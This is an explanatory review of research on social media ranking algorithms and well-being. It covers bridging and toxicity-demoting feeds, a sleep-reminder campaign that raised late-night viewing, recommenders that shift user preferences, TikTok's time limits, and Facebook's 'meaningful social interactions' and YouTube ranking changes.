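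Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2% with the two bridging rankers, though this could be due to chance. It fell by a statistically significant 0.30 minutes a day, or nearly 4%, with Diverse Approval, and hardly changed with the other two rankers.

Time spent and other measures of engagement can also lead to different conclusions. With the Challenging Stereotypes ranker, participants liked, shared and otherwise interacted about 11% more often across the three platforms, but reported a worse experience. A platform that monitored only engagement would have judged the ranker a success.

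The increase on X depended on a limited group who had spent more than five minutes a week there before the experiment. When the team left them out, the increase disappeared, partly because occasional users had little time on X to gain or lose.

Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still serve society better without giving up profit. The results for X support this for time spent on a computer. The data don't include advertising revenue, and they can't show whether people who used Facebook less on their computers used it more on their phones.

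### How strong the evidence is

The six groups add up to 9,709 people, which includes everyone who kept the extension for at least a week. The figure of 9,386 excludes 323 of them who had not completed the first survey.

Many more people dropped out. About 17,100 installed the extension, and nearly half removed it within a week. Only 40% of the final sample answered the last survey, and 53% answered at least one survey after the first. The analysis measures changes within each person, so the attitude results in effect come only from the roughly 5,000 people who answered a later survey.

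People were about equally likely to answer the later surveys whichever ranker they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But people who keep a researcher's extension on their computer for months may not respond to a ranking as most users would. The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or saying they were closer to the Democrats.

The experiment collected data on behaviour for about six months, but its last survey of attitudes was in mid-January, three to four months after the new rankings began. The previous survey was in the week before the election, when three of the rankers had been running on Facebook for only about one to two weeks. The estimates combine both surveys. The team argues that users adjust to a change within about three months, so the effects should last, but the experiment didn't follow attitudes for long enough to confirm this.

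The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If a ranking had no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 0.05 level. A common but strict correction divides that level by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.005 here. The fall in polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not pass this threshold but the decline in user experience (p ≈ 0.002) would, so the evidence for this harmful side effect is stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

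The correction may be too strict for polarisation, because four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every ranker was compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarised, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarisation.

Pooling the rankers, as the team had planned, made it easier to detect a small effect, but no platform would run an average of five rankings. The individual results suggest that it helps to demote hostile posts as well as promote constructive ones, though the difference between the two bridging rankers could be due to chance.

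In other respects, the experiment may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension had no effect on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. Like the Meta experiments, this one couldn't measure how friends and creators would change what they post if everybody's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to strengthen the benefit, but creators could also weaken it by learning to write posts that the classifiers score highly but that are no more constructive.

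Other experiments are broadly consistent with a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on Facebook, so their null result doesn't contradict a fall of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, which makes the two results look more alike than they are. The 2.1 points cover only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also include people's cooler feelings towards their own.

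### Hiding toxic posts

A platform can also hide toxic posts completely. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to do this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

People whose toxic posts were hidden spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic, which would benefit other users. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold people's attention partly by making them curious.

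This doesn't happen everywhere. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that hiding offensive content on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, didn't change how people behaved in two randomised trials with 200,000 users. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that demoted toxic posts increased time on X. It also promoted constructive posts, and users could still reach the toxic ones by scrolling far enough.

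In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if the Perspective classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic. After six weeks, users' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control group's, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

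Half of the control group had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random, and this had no effect on their symptoms. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular, not just from gaps in the feed.

The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post from a friend also shows what people in the reader's circle are talking and arguing about. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary users, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics more than friendships. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning came from the reader's own side, so people missed some of their allies' conversation. They also compared themselves less favourably with others, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour.

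This result needs replication. The main analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the main survey omitted the loneliness questions in the first of two waves. The harm is also surprisingly large, since earlier experiments found that leaving Facebook altogether improved well-being by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. However, the effect was similar in the two waves, one before the 2024 election and one in 2025.

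The ranker that demoted toxic posts in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no detectable effect on well-being, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out harm much above 0.05 standard deviations. The two experiments used different questionnaires, so their results don't directly conflict. If both are right, demoting toxic posts may be safer than hiding them, because people can still find out what their friends are arguing about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest either labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from ordinary users more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

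Average results can also hide harm to some users. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a platform gave some users randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones. On average, they saw fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. But users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 instead of 10, because personalisation had been limiting their exposure. People also used the platform less, which reduced its advertising revenue.

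### Whether platforms should steer political attitudes

Even if such a ranking works, many people would object to a company adjusting how they feel about political parties. Users might not notice the change. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. Those participants had consented to the study, but a platform could change the ranking for millions of people without their consent.

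The rankings also depend on political judgements. Perspective defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values. A campaigner angry about a real injustice can therefore lose exposure just like someone who stirs up anger for attention. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts from the ones it added, and Add News gave half its weight to moderate outlets. Someone who thinks the moderate position is wrong could reasonably regard both rankings as biased.

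Stray and colleagues accept that designing algorithms to shift such attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They reply that they aim to make conflict less destructive, not to end it or make people agree. For this reason they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, and did not try to change people's views on policy. The effect on polarisation did not differ significantly between Democrats and other participants.

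The rankings had similar effects on readers from both parties, which answers the fear that they would push people towards one party. This finding doesn't settle who should decide which kinds of conflict are destructive, and it doesn't show that the rankings treat authors from different parties or movements equally.

Defenders can also argue that every ranking affects attitudes. X's algorithm moved some opinions in a conservative direction. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), an engagement-based feed made people see their own network as more hostile to the other side. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, adds that people increasingly use social media to understand themselves and one another, so the choice of algorithm affects which sides of human nature they see. These points are a good reason not to treat engagement ranking as neutral, but a weaker reason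 to let a company choose which attitudes to encourage, because influencing people as a by-product differs from doing so deliberately.

The case for steering also depends on how much harm affective polarisation does. Stray and colleagues cite research linking it to political violence and weaker democratic norms, but acknowledge that other researchers have found little evidence for this. In their own experiment, polarisation fell without any detectable change in support for violence. A platform could avoid much of the dispute by demoting threats and insults because users dislike them, regardless of the effect on polarisation. Making the new ranking optional would deal with the lack of consent, but few people change their ranking settings, so most feeds would stay the same.

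## When the recommender learns from a well-being intervention

A recommender keeps learning from users while a platform tries to improve their well-being. If the platform adds a reminder to the feed or hides a type of post, people react, and the recommender uses their reactions to choose what they see next. In a large experiment in China, videos that told people to go to sleep led to weeks of extra late-night viewing, and the researchers think the main cause was the recommender learning from people's reactions.

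### How a temporary change can last

Suppose a platform boosts gardening videos for a week. People who rarely saw such videos now watch, skip or like them. The system records these reactions and adjusts its estimate of each person's tastes. After the boost, people who finished the videos keep getting more of them, and perhaps cookery videos too, because people who like one often like the other. The system then uses their reactions to these videos in its next update.

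This may not depend on what a video says. In a lawsuit against TikTok, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts quotes internal documents that describe the company's recommender as "content-neutral". The recommender records what each user watches, skips, likes and shares, then recommends videos that engaged people with similar habits. Such a system counts a video that encourages people to put down their phones as a success if they watch it to the end.

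### The sleep-reminder campaign

The experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most lasted less than 30 seconds. The company promoted the campaign as a contribution to public well-being and also used it as an experiment. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it boosted these videos for a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m., using this formula:

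score = f(user, video, context) + b × I

Here f is the platform's usual ranking score. The boost b is a positive number that the platform kept secret. I equals 1 if the video is a sleep reminder, the user belongs to the chosen 10%, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m., and the user has not yet received a reminder. Otherwise, I equals 0. The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it.

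Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed 100,000 users with the boost and 100,000 without it, all active on the first day. Reminders reached 18.5% of the group with the boost and 2.3% of the group without it, where they appeared through the ordinary ranking.

During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall, which is a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use may have fallen slightly (p < 0.1), so the reminders may have worked as intended for a few users.

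A separate analysis by week, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself, shows how long the effect lasted:

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 3 after | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| Week 6 after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 after | +3.6% | No clear change |

The mix of videos changed too. During the campaign, games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.9%, and the share of anime rose by 2.2%. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4%, and the share about current affairs fell by 1.8%. These changes mostly persisted over the next eight weeks. Despite their smaller share, the number of current-affairs videos rose by 1.4% during the campaign because people were receiving more videos overall.

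The extra late-night use means the campaign missed its goal for the average user. The new mix of videos was a side effect, and some people may have welcomed it. The researchers measured what people watched, but not how they slept or whether they were satisfied.

### The case for unmet demand

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the platform had been showing many users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Users who rarely see such videos have few chances to react to them, so the recommender gets little evidence that it is underestimating their interest. The reminders supplied that evidence, an effect the researchers call "forced exploration".

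In their mathematical model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m is the recommender's estimate of θ, which is also the share it shows. The closer m is to θ, the more the user watches. New data move the estimate towards θ by ω × |θ − m|, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Because changing the ranking is costly, the platform changes it only if

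ω × |θ − m| > Δ

where Δ is a threshold that rises with the cost.

For example, suppose that 50% celebrity content would suit a user best, the feed contains 30%, and Δ is 0.1. If ordinary viewing has an ω of 0.2, it moves the estimate by 0.04, which is less than Δ, so the feed stays at 30%. If the campaign's data have an ω of 0.8, they move the estimate by 0.16, so the feed contains 46% after the campaign. The user then watches more, even though the boost has ended.

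This shows how a short campaign could have a lasting effect, but the model assumes that the recommender's estimate was initially too low. As evidence, the researchers point out that the categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos were receiving before the campaign (p < 0.001). However, celebrity entertainment gained less than games or anime. Its share rose by 1.5% during the campaign and was only 0.6% higher afterwards. If the recommender had mainly discovered a demand for celebrities, that category should probably have gained the most.

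The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content. The recommender had little to learn about people who already received a lot, and there was probably already good evidence that those who received very little weren't interested. The researchers divided users into five groups, ordered from the largest share of celebrity videos in their feeds before the campaign to the smallest. That share then fell by 0.05% in the first group and rose by 1.1% in the second, 1.7% in the third, and 0.6% in each of the last two. The pattern fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the first group is statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

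### Did the reminders work as advertising?

The reminders could also have changed what users wanted. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that if users were only responding to the novelty of the videos, the effect should have faded quickly and been limited to similar content. They take advertising more seriously as an explanation, because advertisements can have lasting effects and increase interest in related products.

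To test this, they split the number of videos watched into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched

The share of recommendations watched rose in nearly every category, and the rise was not clearly larger in categories related to celebrities (p = 0.23). A larger rise there would be expected if the reminders had advertised celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing individual videos within each category. They also considered whether the campaign had made people fonder of the app in general, but that seems less likely because viewing of live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, didn't change.

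The test has a weakness, because recommendations depend on what people watch. If a reminder gave somebody a new interest in celebrities or games, that person would watch more videos about them, and the recommender would soon suggest more. The change would then appear in the recommendations, even though it began with the user.

Late-night viewing could also affect the mix of content without the recommender learning anything. If feeds at 2 a.m. already contained more games and anime than feeds at noon, people who stayed up later would receive more of both. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same time of day would help rule this out.

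The evidence for the smaller category changes is also weaker than it looks. The analysis treats each day of a person's viewing as separate evidence, but somebody who watches games on Monday will probably watch them on Tuesday. When the researchers analysed total use by week, with one figure per person, the margin of error was about three times as large. The effects on late-night use are big enough to remain clear with a margin that wide, but a 1% change in one category may not be.

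### Could one video matter so much?

One reminder is 0.25% of a typical day's feed, but each user received at most one boosted reminder during the campaign. Over eight days, that is about one video in 3,200, and most people in the group didn't receive a reminder.

If the boost affected people only through the reminders, its whole effect must come from the roughly 16% of people who received a reminder because of the boost. On that assumption, Luo, Yao and Zhang estimate that these people's total use rose by 13.5%, or about 15 minutes a day for a typical user, and their late-night use by 93%. The 93% is relative to the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. Relative to the average for those who did, the rise is closer to 60%.

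This is a large effect for one short clip. The boost probably did increase use, since assignment was random and the two groups were very similar beforehand, but how it did so is unknown. The researchers' explanation requires that people watch the reminder, receive more appealing videos as a result, and stay up to watch those, which gives the recommender still more to learn from. This is possible, but nobody has observed it directly.

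There may have been more than one cause. The effect on late-night use halved in the week after the campaign, although the boost had already stopped for everyone who had received a reminder. Perhaps an immediate reaction to the celebrities faded, leaving a smaller but more lasting change in recommendations. An experiment could separate these effects by adding a third group that receives the reminders but whose reactions the platform keeps out of the training data. If late-night use rose less in this group, the difference would be the effect of the recommender learning from the reminders.

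The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. The recommender learns from all users together, so what it learned from people with the boost may have changed other people's feeds. If this also increased their use, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Luo, Yao and Zhang expect such spillovers to be limited, because only 10% of users had the boost and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history. A campaign for everyone could produce more of this shared learning. A test that ended with the campaign would not have measured the effect in later weeks.

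### A well-being message in an engagement system

The campaign added well-being messages to the feed without giving the recommender a well-being goal. The ranking still rewarded predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so keeping people watching at 3 a.m. counted as much as keeping them watching in the afternoon. The platform earns money from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales commissions, all of which depend on people using the app.

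If the value model had included a penalty for predicted use after 1 a.m., the same reactions would have lowered the scores of videos that kept people awake. The experiment therefore shows a risk of adding well-being content to an engagement-based recommender. It doesn't show that ranking for well-being backfires. But a recommender with a well-being goal would also learn from reactions to its own feeds, so if it measured well-being poorly, each update could make its recommendations worse for users.

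### Recommenders that change what people want

In the model behind the sleep-reminder study, users' tastes are fixed and the recommender discovers them, but recommendations can also change tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied why a recommender might learn to do this systematically. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more videos suit them. A system trained to maximise engagement over many visits can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever produces the most engagement.

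The researchers simulated users whose tastes gradually adapted to what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over a series of interactions.

Carroll and colleagues then valued the items that users chose in three ways:

- by the users' tastes at the time
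- by their original tastes
- by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random

The random recommendations were a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers also trained a recommender to maximise the sum of all three values, which penalises it for moving people's tastes far from where they would otherwise have been. The results were:

| Recommender's goal | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
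|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term sum of all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised for long-term engagement achieved 31% more engagement than the one that optimised for immediate engagement, but its users ended up with items that were worthless to them by their original tastes. Maximising all three values largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower than with the long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe it as only slightly lower, though few companies would consider a 30% loss slight.

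A real platform can't observe people's tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. They used this model to train new recommenders and to estimate the sum of the three values for each. A platform could have learned from the estimates that the penalised recommender was better than the unpenalised one, but not by how much, because the model put the unpenalised one's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

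The researchers chose a simulation in which a recommender would do better by changing people's tastes, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do it. The penalty applies to any large departure from the two baselines, so it could reduce recommendations that help somebody discover jazz as well as those that draw them into gambling videos.

The same incentive could affect a recommender trained on long-term satisfaction instead of engagement, since people who are easy to please give better ratings. This incentive also makes the sleep-reminder result harder to interpret. The campaign may have revealed an existing taste for certain videos or created a new one, and either would increase viewing and change later feeds in similar ways.

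### Time limits and break reminders

A time limit interrupts people but sits outside the feed, so it doesn't compete with videos for a place in the ranking. In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Those who opted out would get a prompt to set their own limit, Fortune (2023) reported.

TikTok had a lot of use to reduce. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, TikTok's data showed that almost one in five of its 13- to 15-year-old users, and one in four of its 16- to 18-year-olds, were on the app between midnight and 5 a.m. In a 2020 company survey of over 2,300 users, average agreement with the statement "I spend too much time on TikTok" was 4.0 out of 5.

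In TikTok's tests of the limit, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reports these figures from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. It gives no margin of error, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Kentucky alleges that this was partly by design. Users could easily bypass the limit, and TikTok's first measure of its success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Reducing teenagers' screen time was not one of the measures. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok allegedly planned to reconsider the design if the limit reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have been nearly 11 minutes a day, about seven times the fall in the tests.

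The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges more broadly that TikTok strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce the time people spend on the app. These claims come from TikTok's opponents in court, who chose which documents to quote. A TikTok spokesman told NPR that the Kentucky material "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. If the allegations are accurate, TikTok designed the limit not to reduce use much, which would explain its small effect, and a stricter limit might do more.

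Break reminders can even increase engagement by some measures. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down while viewing and recovers during breaks:

- rate of change of v = v × [β × z × (1 − p) − α]
- rate of change of z = z × [γ × (1 − z) − δ × v × (1 − p)]

Here v is how often the user asks for another item, z is the user's interest, and p is the share of requests that the app answers with a suggestion to take a break. The constants describe how appealing the recommendations are (β), how quickly the habit fades (α), how quickly interest recovers (γ) and how quickly viewing uses it up (δ).

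With α = 1, β = 4 and γ = δ = 1, a user who never gets a break settles at 0.75 requests per unit of time. If the app answers half of all requests with a break, the rate rises by a third to 1.0, but the user sees only 0.5 items per unit of time instead of 0.75. Engagement therefore rises if the platform counts requests and falls if it counts items viewed.

Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm schedules breaks to maximise how often people interact with the app. In tests on simulated behaviour based on two real datasets, it produced more long-term engagement than approaches based only on the immediate response. The breaks might also benefit users, but the algorithm would produce the same schedule if they didn't.

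## How publishers, creators and users respond to a new goal

Publishers, political parties and video makers watch which of their posts do well under a new ranking and make more like them. A new goal therefore changes a feed first by reordering existing posts and then by changing which posts people make.

A new ranking goal can change both which existing posts people see and what publishers write, and these two effects can work in opposite directions. In an invented example, 10% of the posts people see are hostile, and the platform starts ranking by predicted comments. Among existing posts, news from friends attracts the most comments, so the hostile share falls to 8%. Publishers then notice that their hostile posts get more comments than their other work, so they write more of them, and the share rises to 15%. A test on a group of users too small for publishers to notice would have shown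 a fall of 2 percentage points, but the full launch raises the share by 5 points overall.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a major change to its News Feed, which it said was meant to improve well-being. Its own staff later warned that the change was making discussion on the platform angrier, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 investigation by Hagey and Horwitz for *The Wall Street Journal*.

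Facebook's product managers had been working to show people relevant content. Mark Zuckerberg now told them to aim for more contact between users and the people close to them. He cited research finding that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He said he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

The company also hoped, less publicly, that the new ranking would reverse a decline in user activity. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave.

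Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to the television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about who was responding than about the type of response. The question covered the people giving and receiving feedback, but not everyone else who would see the post because of that feedback.

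By Facebook's business measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, but comments declined more slowly than before, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more trustworthy and more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, and the survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

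Many publishers lost traffic in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart. Facebook had accepted that publishers would lose traffic and had warned them to expect it, so the side effect was how they responded to the loss.

That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had attracted 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed or argued with one another about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share was a plain reshare, the post earned as many points, before multipliers, as 545,000 likes. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti wrote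 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

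In internal memos, data scientists described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", meaning politics and news. They blamed much of this on the weight given to reshares, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

The evidence that favouring reshares spreads misinformation is strong. Facebook could measure in its own data that reshares contained more misinformation, so a ranking that favoured them would spread more of it even if nobody wrote anything new. The evidence that producers adapted is weaker because it is mostly their own testimony. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the ranking, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. But the complaints came from several countries and from organisations with little else in common, and some were embarrassing to admit.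 An outside measurement found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but it is of limited use because that period began with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

### The partial repair and Facebook's reply

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are posts reshared to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Attention later turned to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts led to less false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

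The integrity team wanted to extend the fix. Anna Stepanov, who led the team's work on it, wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced this metric as a proxy for well-being, and was now using it as a reason to leave a harmful side effect in place. In 2021 the company began the wider reduction for political posts, and it later demoted politics.

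Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry emoji, eventually to zero. Internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Reducing the weight limited the spread of such posts.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied to the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is fair about polarisation in general, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned the posts that the ranking encouraged. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team's job is to find and reduce the damage. The team had found a remedy in this case, and the dispute was over how much engagement the company would give up for it.

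Facebook's stated goal was well-being, but its proxy was a weighted count of comments, messages, reactions and reshares, which are all forms of engagement. The case therefore shows what can happen when a platform swaps one mix of engagement signals for another and treats the new mix as a sign of well-being. Facebook didn't rank by users' reported well-being, so the case is not evidence that doing so would make people angrier. It does suggest that any proxy will attract producers who can raise it easily, as angry arguments are an easy way to get comments.

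### Choosing weights that producers can't easily exploit

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how a platform should weight different kinds of behaviour when producers respond to the weights. (Smitha Milli also led the Twitter study of stated preferences.) In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the recommender predicts several behaviours for each item:

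prediction = value of the item + bias + noise + producer's effort

The bias accounts for people being more inclined to click on some items, for example, regardless of their value. The effort is anything a producer does to attract a behaviour without improving the item, such as writing a misleading headline.

Three properties of a behaviour matter. It is faithful to value if users do it much more often with better items than with worse ones. It is noisy if the platform predicts it with large random errors, often because the behaviour is rare. It is hard to game if producers need a lot of money or effort to fake it.

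The weights that are best for the user follow a simple rule:

weight ∝ faithfulness ÷ variance of the noise

One of the paper's simulations has two behaviours with the same faithfulness, 1.75, and noise variances of 1 and 3. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 1.75 and 0.58, which become weights of 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to add up to 1. With these weights, the better item ranks first about 92% of the time, compared with 89% if the weights are equal or the platform ignores the noisier behaviour completely. The noisier behaviour should therefore still get some weight, but it would have to be three times as faithful as the other to get the same weight.

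The rule doesn't include resistance to gaming. In the model's equilibrium, each producer's effort on a behaviour is proportional to the behaviour's weight divided by the cost of gaming it. In the example, producers put three times as much effort into the first behaviour as the second if both cost the same to game. Because both producers make the same effort, it cancels out and the ranking is the same as if neither had gamed the system. Gaming wastes the producers' time but doesn't harm the user. A platform that wants to spare producers this waste should give more weight to behaviours that are costly to game.

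The conclusion about users depends on the assumption that effort does not change an item's value. Milli and colleagues note that the conclusion would fail if effort made items better, and it would also fail if effort made them worse. The Polish party wrote more negative posts rather than just promoting its old ones harder, and rivals doing the same would not have protected readers. If a platform is worried about that kind of response, resistance to gaming should matter for its users too.

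The researchers also tried their rule on data about links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the sign that a user valued a link, and judged the faithfulness of the five other reactions, including likes and angry faces, by their correlation with "love". They ranked popular links from each month of 2017 using weights calculated from the month before. They compared their rule with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's reported weights, which gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like.

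The rule produced the most user value by this definition. As a welcome side effect, it recommended less misinformation and more links from high-quality sites than either alternative, although the formula did not include accuracy. But the test reordered old links, so publishers could not respond to the new weights. It also left out comments and reshares, which earned the most points under the 2018 system. A "love" reaction is also a rough measure of value.

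To learn how faithfully a behaviour reflects value, a platform has to ask the right people. In a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote, Facebook says it derived the base weights for interactions from experiments on their value to the person who posted. But a comment that the poster values can annoy many readers.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Resistance to gaming is probably the hardest of the three properties to measure, because producers take time to adapt and they share tactics. The best evidence is often what producers say about their methods. In 2012, YouTube moved its ranking from clicks towards watch time to discourage clickbait. Creators had described their tactics to the company, and it warned them that many of these, including making their videos shorter, might now backfire.

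When clicks counted, creators had a reason to make shorter videos, because a ten-minute video cut in half could get two clicks from the same viewer. Watch time removed this incentive, since the total is ten minutes either way, and it also made misleading titles less profitable. However, it made padding more profitable. Somebody who can explain a repair in four minutes gains by taking eight, provided that viewers stay.

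Milli and colleagues don't measure how much longer videos became, so this case is clearer evidence of a change in creators' incentives than of a change in their videos. YouTube has since given more weight to explicit responses such as likes and dislikes, again to discourage clickbait titles.

### Conspiracy videos on other platforms

Users can respond to a new ranking by finding and sharing the demoted content elsewhere. On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform users in harmful ways. The videos stayed on the site, so people could still post links to them.

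Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, examined what happened to those links on Twitter and Reddit. They collected about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from the four months before and after the announcement. YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it stopped recommending, so the researchers used three sets that it had probably affected:

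- 6,752 videos that a classifier had labelled as conspiracy content
- about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that often produced such content
- about 41,000 videos from 69 politically extreme channels known as the Alternative Influence Network

For comparison, they used about 790,000 videos from 65 mainstream news channels. For each set, a statistical model estimated whether sharing jumped at the announcement and whether its daily trend changed afterwards, allowing for the total number of YouTube links and for sharing on the previous day:

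| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as conspiracy | Down 0.8% a day | Down 0.6% a day |
| Alternative Influence Network | Down 0.4% a day | Down 0.3% a day |
| Conspiracy-oriented channels | No clear change | Up about 16% at once |
| Mainstream news | Up 0.2% a day | Up about 10% at once, then 0.1% a day |

After the announcement, labelled conspiracy videos' average share of all YouTube links was 21% lower on Twitter and 41% lower on Reddit. On the face of it, demoting the videos on YouTube also reduced sharing on other platforms, which would be a welcome side effect for a company that aimed only to clean up its own recommendations.

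The fall may not have been entirely real. The labelled videos came from a collection of the videos YouTube recommended most. Once YouTube stopped recommending new conspiracy videos, fewer could enter the collection, so links to it might have fallen even if people were sharing conspiracy videos as often as before. The set drawn from conspiracy-oriented channels doesn't have this problem, because it includes everything the channels had published, and links to it didn't fall. The timing also fits poorly for the Alternative Influence Network. YouTube's recommendations of these channels fell sharply in February, from 7.8% to 0.4% in one sample, but sharing didn't clearly fall until May.

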